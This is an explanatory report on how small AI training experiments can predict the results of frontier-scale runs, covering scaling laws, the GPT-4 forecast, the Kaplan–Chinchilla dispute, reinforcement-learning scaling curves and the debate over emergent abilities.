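# Phenomena that appear only in the largest AI training runs, and how far experiments can shrink

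## What does it mean for an AI experiment to have a minimum size?

The minimum size of an AI experiment is the least computation with which researchers can answer a given question reliably enough to act on the answer. Companies that build large AI models cannot afford to try every idea at full size, so they try ideas in small training runs and carry the successful ones into a large run, hoping that the results will hold. Some things, however, came to light only in the largest runs: abilities that smaller models lacked, sudden failures of training, hardware faults, and the value of methods that had looked worthless in a small test. Each case raises the question of whether a smaller experiment would have shown the same thing.

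### Training runs and what they cost

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) that a computer adjusts during a training run. At each step, the computer compares the model's predictions for a stretch of text with the actual tokens, then shifts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. Training lowers the loss, which is the average error of the predictions. Researchers can express it in bits. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit per token, and a model that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 2.

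Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and that training does not adjust, such as the width of the model or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They strongly affect the results of small experiments. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters on two versions of one dataset, the second with more duplicate text removed. The first version gave the better model at one learning rate, but the second did at a slightly higher one. Anyone who had run only one of these comparisons would have drawn a confident conclusion about the data that depended partly on the learning rate.

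Researchers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Frontier runs, those at or near the largest compute in use anywhere at the time, use far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the scientific evidence for decision-makers, put the largest runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One H800, a data-centre chip with a peak rate of about 10^15 operations per second, would need some 3,200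 years at that rate to perform 10^26 operations. Chips reach only a fraction of their peak rate in real training, so a run takes months even when developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips.

Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and a model half as large takes a quarter of the compute to train. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for the sizes they used, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

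Companies use this freedom heavily. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the operations performed is probably smaller than their share of spending.

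### Reliable enough for what?

A proxy experiment is a smaller or cheaper run that researchers use to answer a question about a larger one. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give such questions an exact form. Take a training recipe ψ, meaning everything about a run that its developers control, from the architecture and the data to the random seeds. Let *a* be a proposed change to the recipe and *y* an outcome of interest, such as the loss or a benchmark score. The effect of the change is

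τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. (The formula needs averages because two runs of one recipe can differ by chance.) Hardly anyone can afford to measure τ for a frontier recipe. Researchers measure it for a scaled-down recipe ψ′ instead and rely on the two effects to agree, or to differ in a way they can predict.

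The minimum size of an experiment depends on how reliably it must lead to the right decision. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that an experiment using *c* FLOP does so, and *p*\* the probability the decision-maker requires. The minimum size is the smallest *c* at which *p*(*c*) reaches *p*\*. If the frontier run uses *C* FLOP and *c* is this minimum, the extrapolation factor is *x* = *C*/*c*, so *x* = 1,000 means a thousandth of the compute suffices.

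Magnusson and colleagues measured something very close to *p*(*c*). They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text collections, and checked how often a small model correctly predicts which of two collections is better for the largest model. Models of about 150 million parameters were right in roughly 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by about the same factor. Even for this one question, then, the minimum size depends on how much accuracy a team needs, and it is much larger for 95% than for 80%.

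How reliable an experiment should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The 80% figure counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal collections the same as a wrong choice between a good one and a bad one, though the first mistake may do no harm. A team predicting whether a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars will collapse halfway needs higher reliability.

Even a full-size run can give the wrong answer. Magnusson and colleagues repeated their 1-billion-parameter runs with three random seeds and found that, for some data collections, benchmark accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points. If two collections truly differ by half a point, comparing one full-size run of each will often rank them in the wrong order. The minimum experiment for detecting such a small difference is therefore more than one full-size run per collection.

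The minimum size also depends on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, Magnusson and colleagues got consistent predictions from models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions beat guessing only when they came from partly trained copies of the target models. The models and text collections were the same for both tests.

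The minimum size also depends on how results are measured, and a better measurement can lower it. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) note that reasoning ability often becomes reliable only above 7 billion parameters, which has led developers to use proxy models of up to 15 billion. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and trended downward as training data increased. When they replaced accuracy with a weighted loss on worked solutions written by a frontier model, the small model's scores tracked the performance of models 13 and 32 times its size.

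All these numbers come from small target runs. By the formula above, the largest runs by Magnusson and colleagues used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one hundred-thousandth of the compute of a frontier run in 2025. An extrapolation factor of 100,000 that works for that target is not evidence that the same factor works for a frontier run.

The "size" of an experiment can also mean either its largest single run or the sum of all its runs. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), which concerns the systems that choose what to show each user of a website, estimates the compute needed for a sweep of five runs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of full scale. The largest takes a quarter of the compute of a full run, but the five together take about 55%. The sweep may still be the only option, because the full model may not fit into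 the memory of the chips set aside for experiments.

### First seen at scale, or visible only at scale

A phenomenon first seen in a large training run might also appear in a smaller experiment. Showing that it can appear only in a large run is much harder, because that is a claim about every experiment anyone might design. Suppose a restaurant's fuses blow on its first fully booked night. The owner could have produced the same fault on a quiet afternoon by switching on all the ovens at once. But she would need an actual crowd to find out whether the queue at the door would annoy the neighbours.

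Teams training very large models reported instabilities that had not appeared in smaller models with the same hyperparameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of these in small models by raising the learning rate, and the remedies that had worked at large scale also worked there. The earlier small runs had not shown the instabilities because their learning rates were too low.

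Wortsman and colleagues knew what to look for because large runs had already shown them the faults. Reproducing a known problem in a small experiment shows that researchers can study it at that scale, but not that they would have found it there. König and colleagues add that small runs of proxy models cannot by themselves establish that a result carries over to a larger scale, so somebody has to check it with larger runs. Even where the minimum size for studying a phenomenon is tiny, a few large runs may have been needed to establish that the tiny ones can be trusted.

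### A new run, or a finished model

Some questions about frontier models require no training at all, because researchers can answer them by studying a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters that can be run, examined or trained further. For example, they can test a checkpoint to see whether the model gives a false answer under pressure from a user. Strictly speaking, they would need a new training run to find out whether it would do so less often if its developers had left certain texts out of its training data.

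Training a new model from the start takes far more compute than working with an existing one, so researchers often continue training from a checkpoint or fine-tune a finished model (train it briefly on extra data) instead. König and colleagues warn that this can change the question. In studies of privacy, for example, researchers want to know how much private text a model memorises when it sees that text once during its original training. To save compute, they often fine-tune a model on the text several times. Repetition strengthens memorisation, while a model tends to forget examples that it saw only once and early in training, so fine-tuning overstates the leak even when the model is the right size.

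Access to a finished frontier model can also make new training experiments cheaper. Koh and colleagues were able to use a 1-billion-parameter proxy because they had worked solutions from a frontier model. Producing those solutions took no new large training run, only a model that someone had already paid to train.

### What the phenomenon depends on

Whether a small experiment can stand in for a large one depends mostly on what causes the phenomenon. Total compute is often only a proxy for something else that grows with it.

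Sometimes an experiment's minimum size depends on the model's capability. A model that answers at random on a reasoning test has no reasoning to study. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of 300 million to 3 billion parameters scored no better than chance on such tests. In these cases, the experiment needs a model above the capability threshold or a finer measure that detects progress below it. A capable model need not be a frontier model, however, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as training methods improve.

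In other cases a training setting is responsible, such as the width or the learning rate, and a small model can show the same problem if that setting is pushed far enough. Wind tunnel tests work on a similar principle. A scale model of a wing gives the right answer when the quantities that govern the flow match those of real flight, chiefly the Reynolds number (which compares the air's momentum with its stickiness) and the speed relative to sound. Engineers can make up for the model's small size with faster, denser or colder air. Wortsman and colleagues made a comparable adjustment to the learning rate. Unless they applied a remedy, the learning rate at which their models broke down fell as the models grew, so a higher rate in a small model could cause the trouble that a larger one met at an ordinary rate. Aerodynamics has well-tested equations that identify the quantities to match, but researchers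 are still working out the list for neural networks.

The number of machines matters for a different reason. If light bulbs last 1,000 hours on average, ten bulbs left on will need a replacement about every four days, and 1,000 bulbs will need one about every hour. Similarly, a training job on tens of thousands of chips constantly has rare faults, while a job on eight chips may never have one. An experiment on these faults therefore needs enough machines running for long enough, but the model they train doesn't need to be good.

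Lastly, the ranking of methods may change as compute grows. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not obvious. They became important as models grew. Small experiments are most dangerous in cases like this, because they produce a clear but wrong result. However, engineers can calculate memory savings without training a model, so multi-query attention is limited evidence that large runs are necessary. A method whose benefit appeared only in the loss of a large model would be stronger evidence.

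### Why it matters for automated AI research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and some researchers expect this to set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made improvements in software speed up AI progress while the stock of chips stays the same. The minimum size of a useful experiment affects whether that could happen. Suppose a developer's compute for experiments equals that of ten frontier runs. If a useful experiment takes a hundredth of a frontier run, the developer can run 1,000 of them, however many automated researchers it has. If a hundred-thousandth is enough, it can run a million. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, once systems reach expert level at today's running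 costs. They also report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion would not be possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, and that nobody yet knows whether they do.

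## How well do small training runs predict large ones?

When developers train a series of language models in the same way with increasing compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve, and researchers extend it to estimate the loss of larger runs before doing them. OpenAI used one to forecast the loss of GPT-4 from runs at least 1,000 times smaller. Another scaling law, published in 2020, led developers to build models with too many parameters and too little training data until a second study corrected it in 2022.

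### The formula and how researchers fit it

In its simplest form, a scaling law relates the loss *L* to the training compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *a* · *C*^(−*b*).

*L*∞ is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. It remains because a text can continue in several reasonable ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *L*∞ from their runs. If *b* is 0.1, multiplying compute by 1,000 halves the reducible loss, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

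To fit the formula, researchers train models at several levels of compute, subtract a trial value of *L*∞ from each loss, and plot the remainders against compute on logarithmic axes. If the trial value is right, the points lie on a straight line with slope −*b*. Extending the line gives the forecast for a larger run. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line to its best runs above 10^16 FLOP.

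A more detailed version separates the two ways of spending compute. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens,

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *u*/*N*^α + *v*/*D*^β.

The term with *u* is the error from the model being too small, and the term with *v* is the error from training on too little text. Compute *C* is about 6*ND*, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. The loss is lowest when *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* grows as *C*^(α/(α+β)). Lourie and colleagues show that the loss at this best split follows the simple formula with *b* = αβ/(α+β). If α and β are equal, parameters and data should both grow as the square root of compute. If β is larger than α, parameters should grow faster than data. A small error in either exponent therefore changes the model size and amount of data a developer chooses.

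### How a small error grows

Suppose *b* is really 0.1 and a team estimates it as 0.105. When the team extrapolates by a factor of 1,000, its forecast of the reducible loss is off by a factor of 1,000^0.005, or about 3.5%. Loss falls so slowly when *b* is 0.1 that each 1% reduction in reducible loss takes about 10% more compute. Lowering it by 3.5% takes about 1.4 times as much compute, so the forecast error is equivalent to a 40% error in compute.

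Ordinary noise can cause an error of that size. In one set of experiments in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), runs that differed only in their random seed had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.006 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If two runs a hundredfold apart in compute have reducible losses of 0.5 and 0.32 nats, noise of 0.006 nats in each typically shifts the slope of the line between them by about 0.005. More runs would average out some of this noise.

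That calculation assumes the team knows *L*∞, which it also has to estimate. The table below gives the loss in nats under two invented scaling laws. Law A has an irreducible loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.1, while Law B has 1.8 and 0.066.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 2.397 | 2.401 |
| 100 | 2.315 | 2.315 |
| 100,000 | 2.158 | 2.126 |

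A team whose runs span 1 to 100 units of compute cannot tell these laws apart, because they never differ by more than 0.004 nats in that range. At 1,000 times the compute of the team's largest run, they differ by 0.03 nats, which is only 1.5% of the total loss and would be hard to see on a graph. But if law A is true, reaching the loss that law B predicts at that scale would take about ten times the planned compute. One more run at 1,000 units, where the laws differ by 0.008 nats, would begin to separate them, and it would still be 100 times smaller than the target run.

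### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known successful forecast is now more than three years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the simple formula to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss. The company measured this loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

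OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, which is closer to what users care about. It used a similar formula, in which the average of −log(pass rate) across problems falls as a power of compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its forecasts before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

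The hardest problems had to be left out, because if a small model never solves a problem, it has no pass rate to extrapolate. The method therefore works for abilities that small models already have in a weak form, but it cannot show whether a score might jump from zero at a larger scale. OpenAI also gave an example where extrapolation would have failed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a past decision by what was known at the time, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

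OpenAI published no numerical error for its loss forecast and did not disclose GPT-4's compute, size or architecture. It also chose which forecasts to describe. The report is good evidence that loss can be extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or more, but much weaker evidence that most teams could do it. Published work from outside the large companies usually claims less. For example, Will Held wrote in a May 2026 Open Athena blog post, cited in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), that his scaling laws reach 300 times past the fitted runs.

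### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A scaling law describes models trained equally well at every size. This is hard to arrange because the best hyperparameters change as models grow, and frontier runs are too expensive to repeat with many different learning rates. OpenAI gave this difficulty as its main reason for wanting methods that behave predictably across scales.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a way to tune a narrow model and reuse the best settings in a wide one. Each unit in a layer of a neural network adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Common training methods move each parameter by about the same amount per step, whatever the width of the layer. In a layer 32 times as wide, 32 times as many small changes add up, so the unit's output moves about 32 times as far. A learning rate that suited the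 narrow model is then much too high for the wide one. Their method divides the learning rate of these layers by their width, and adjusts the starting values and the output layer by related rules, so that a training step has about the same effect at every width. At equal depth, a model 32 times as wide has about 1,000 times as many parameters, so researchers can search for good settings on a model about a thousandth of the size.

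Its sequel, *Tensor Programs VI* (2024), deals with depth. Lourie and colleagues list further work by Dey and colleagues (2025) and Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2026). Other teams find the best settings at several small sizes, fit a curve to them and extend it to larger sizes.

Both approaches work reasonably well, and Lourie and colleagues suggest this is because large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters. They drew hyperparameters at random and measured the share of draws that gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Small models therefore need more careful tuning than large ones, for which roughly right settings are often good enough.

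Scaling laws fitted to small models can predict larger ones poorly when researchers try too few hyperparameter settings at each scale. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. With only 4 or 16 settings at each scale, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Lowering the learning rate gradually during each run also cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

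Such a search takes relatively little compute, since 256 runs at 34 million parameters use only a quarter as much as a single run at 1 billion. But the extrapolation was also modest, from 34 to 268 million parameters, which multiplies compute by about 60 if data grows in proportion. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss further compounds small errors. They recommend using small runs mainly to learn how a model behaves as it grows, for example which of two designs improves faster.

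### The wrong balance of parameters and data

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and comparatively little on more data, and developers followed this advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Lourie and colleagues attribute the under-training of several early large models, including GPT-3, to the 2020 advice.

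Porian and colleagues (2024) and Pearce and Song (2024) later traced much of the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the causes as small model sizes, uncounted embedding parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up. Porian and colleagues also pointed to hyperparameter tuning that varied with scale.

Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. The embedding table holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 256, it has 12.8 million parameters, while the rest of a four-layer model has about 3 million. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the table is only about 3% of the total. Leaving it out cuts the small model's parameter count fivefold but barely changes the large model's, which alters the slope of any line fitted through both.

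Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. If it always lasts 3,000 steps, it takes up 30% of a 10,000-step run but only 1% of a 300,000-step run. Short runs then look worse than they should, and a curve fitted to their results overstates the effect of having less data.

The error was also hard to see because a moderately wrong split raises the loss very little. If α and β both equal 0.2 in the detailed formula, *b* equals 0.1. Suppose a rule increases parameters as *C*^0.7 when the right power is 0.5, and gives the right split at some starting size. After a tenfold increase in compute, the model is 1.6 times too large and has 1.6 times too little data, but its reducible loss is only 0.4% above the best possible, a difference that seed noise would hide. After a 100,000-fold increase, the split is wrong by a factor of 10, the reducible loss is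 11% too high, and a correct split would reach the same loss with about 2.8 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the two published rules, which are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge beyond it.

Larger runs alone did not reveal the mistake. Developers trained several very large models under the 2020 rule, but the mistake isn't visible in a single model with the wrong split, because its loss is still lower than that of any smaller model. Finding it required comparing different splits at the same compute, at a scale where the difference exceeded the noise. The formula does not require that scale to be the frontier.

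More careful small runs would probably have prevented the false conclusion, since counting parameters properly and shortening the warm-up take no extra compute. It is less clear that they would have established the right one. Lourie and colleagues forced the two exponents to be equal, which amounts to assuming the 2022 rule. The forecast improved slightly for their largest model and got worse for the models just below it, so their small runs were compatible with equal growth but did not rule out unequal growth. They also found that different ways of counting parameters made little difference to how well the laws fitted, so correct counting alone might not have been enough. A set of well-tuned small runs, plus a few medium-sized ones with deliberately different splits, would probably have fixed the problem with the least compute.

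Like Wortsman and colleagues, the researchers who traced the error knew what they were looking for, whereas in 2020 nobody knew that the warm-up was worth checking. Lourie and colleagues also had hindsight when they applied their method to an old dispute about where to place a model's normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady size. Their small runs favoured placing the layers before each main operation, but the field had already settled on that answer after years of work. A test on an open question would be more convincing.

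In the debate about automated research, Chan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. That is fair for forecasting the loss of a fixed recipe. But a developer usually wants to know which recipe to choose, and the first study's answer to that question was wrong.

### Predicting loss and predicting usefulness

A forecast of a language model's loss is useful only if it also helps predict what the model will be able to do. Loss and ability are less closely related than smooth loss curves suggest.

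Lourie and colleagues report that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or the way they split text into tokens, provided that they had the same training data. This supports forecasting in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to a benchmark score. Researchers can fit both steps on a ladder, a series of small models of increasing size, as *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) does.

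The condition about data is a serious limitation, however, because many experiments test changes to the training data, and two models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities. Wang and colleagues' duplicate-removal experiment and Magnusson and colleagues' comparison of text collections both test such changes.

Even with the data held fixed, scores on individual benchmarks can be erratic. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe tasks on which scores level off or fall as models grow. They argue that no simple formula fits every task, and that average loss loses useful information because errors on a few important tokens are hidden among thousands of easy ones. They therefore trained a neural network on the records of openly available models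 to predict how accuracy on each task would change. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula.

An error of 2 points is small enough for product planning but too large for most research decisions, which depend on differences of a point or less between two training recipes. A developer might therefore know quite accurately how good its next model will be and still not know which of two recipes would make it better. To choose between them, it needs the prediction errors for the two recipes to cancel, and they may not if the recipes scale differently.

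### Reinforcement learning

The forecasts so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The compute used for this stage has grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

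Khatri and colleagues fitted RL results with an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. If *R* is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training, then

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the success rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling the method would reach with unlimited compute, *C*mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000, and the results followed the curve. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and continued to 45,000. They extrapolated by factors of 2 and a little under 3, in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours overall.

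The forecast depended heavily on the formula. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the real run levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's prediction to 74%. Khatri and colleagues' curve predicted 64.5% from either starting point. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to a later stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, which a small experiment would not reach. Three repeated runs of their recipe had ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

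RL also offers clear examples of methods whose ranking reverses as training continues. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling, 64.5% instead of 61%. Their fitted values imply that the longer limit pulls ahead only after more than 30,000 GPU-hours, assuming the model starts with a success rate of a third or less. A team that compared scores after 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of many of their test runs, would have picked the setting with the lower ceiling. Comparing fitted ceilings can avoid this, but the fit needs a run long enough to show where the curve bends. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the data were enough to fit the full S-shaped curve reliably only for models with 20 million parameters.

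Some recipes fail before they reach a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers overran the length limit, so a test that stopped at 3,000 hours would have looked stable. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also describes runs that the S-shaped curve could not fit, for which the researchers used the best score before the collapse. Even for runs that did not collapse, they fitted the curve to 71% of the data on average and checked it on the remaining 29%, an extrapolation of about 1.4 times.

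Later work has complicated the picture without extending predictions much further. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give theoretical reasons to expect S-shaped curves, but found that fitted curves predicted later performance more or less accurately depending on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, language models forecast RL reward curves better than curve-fitting formulas did, with scores of 0.43 and 0.13, but the curves were still hard to forecast. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that pretraining loss predicted a model's score after long RL training better than it predicted the score before RL. If that holds for much larger models, part of an RL forecast could come from a pretraining scaling law.

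The gap between the training measure and usefulness is wider in RL than in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Mathematics scores could be misleading too, because after training the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. Khatri and colleagues found that when the model learned from only a small batch of answers at each step, scores on held-out problems kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stagnated. A curve fitted to the held-out scores would have correctly forecast further gains on those problems but missed the stagnation on outside benchmarks, which better reflect what the developer wants.

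Companies may be able to do much better than this in private. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues observed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. The public studies, including *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) on how to divide the compute spent generating answers, come mostly from outside the teams that train frontier models. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 2 to 3 at most, and their forecasts had not yet failed at that point. But a developer relying on that range would need to spend a third to a half of the full RL budget before it could trust the forecast, compared with a thousandth for forecasting GPT-4's loss.

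## Do abilities appear suddenly in large models, and can small models foretell them?

Researchers can extend a trend from small models to larger ones only if the small models already show it. On some tests, small language models score no better than guessing while much larger ones do well, so the small models' scores show no trend to extend. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real and how many result from how people score the answers. The answer affects how small experiments can be, because a developer cannot use a small model to improve an ability that the small model appears to lack.

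### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases from published results in which test scores stayed near chance until training compute reached a certain level, then rose well above chance. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these abilities.

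The table shows three of their cases. The results for three-digit arithmetic and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, come from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and no model that Wei and colleagues examined beat chance on it until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters. The last column compares each run with one of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025.

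| Test | Parameters when the score rose | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1/4,300 |
| MMLU | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/320 |
| Word in Context | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1/40 |

These runs were among the largest of their day, but a frontier developer could now repeat any of them as an experiment. Wei and colleagues also expected the required sizes to fall, since better data or training could produce the same ability with less compute. This has happened with MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the exam after training on more and better-filtered text.

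### How marking can turn a gradual gain into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model's chance *p* of getting a single token right improves smoothly as the model grows. If a test gives credit only when every token is right, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting an *L*-token answer right is *p*^*L*. For a ten-token answer, raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 raises that chance from 11% to 60%.

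| Chance of getting each token right | Ten-token answer right | Hundred-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.8 | 11% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 61% |

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of *p* = 0.5 answers about one ten-token question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten and look the same as a model that knows nothing. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a score that rose gradually across that range would look like a sudden jump at the top.

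Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump when scored by exact answers, but improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong characters. When the researchers generated many more test questions, even the smallest models got more exact answers than chance would give, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

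"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives all or no credit for a multiple-choice answer. The figure is only suggestive, because it depends partly on how many tasks used those metrics. The paper's re-scored arithmetic answers are stronger evidence, since the models and their outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. For arithmetic, at least, a small experiment with a finer score and a larger test would have shown progress long before the reported jump.

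### What a forecaster would have needed

A quantity that improves smoothly can help forecast a sudden jump in a score only if somebody measured it before the jump and knew how it related to that score. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the ordinary scores stayed near chance. They noted that this did not show at what size the ordinary scores would rise.

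The relationship is hard to use for long answers, as the last column of that table shows. A forecaster who predicts *p* = 0.99 when the truth is 0.995 is off by half a percentage point, but the predicted success rate on a hundred-token answer is 37% and the actual rate is 61%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Many tasks have no single correct string of tokens. A program can solve a problem in many ways, so a smooth score against one reference solution may be a poor guide to whether the program runs.

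Users often care about the abrupt score anyway. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is useless to an accountant.

The relationship between loss and test scores can also change with the details of the experiment. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend.

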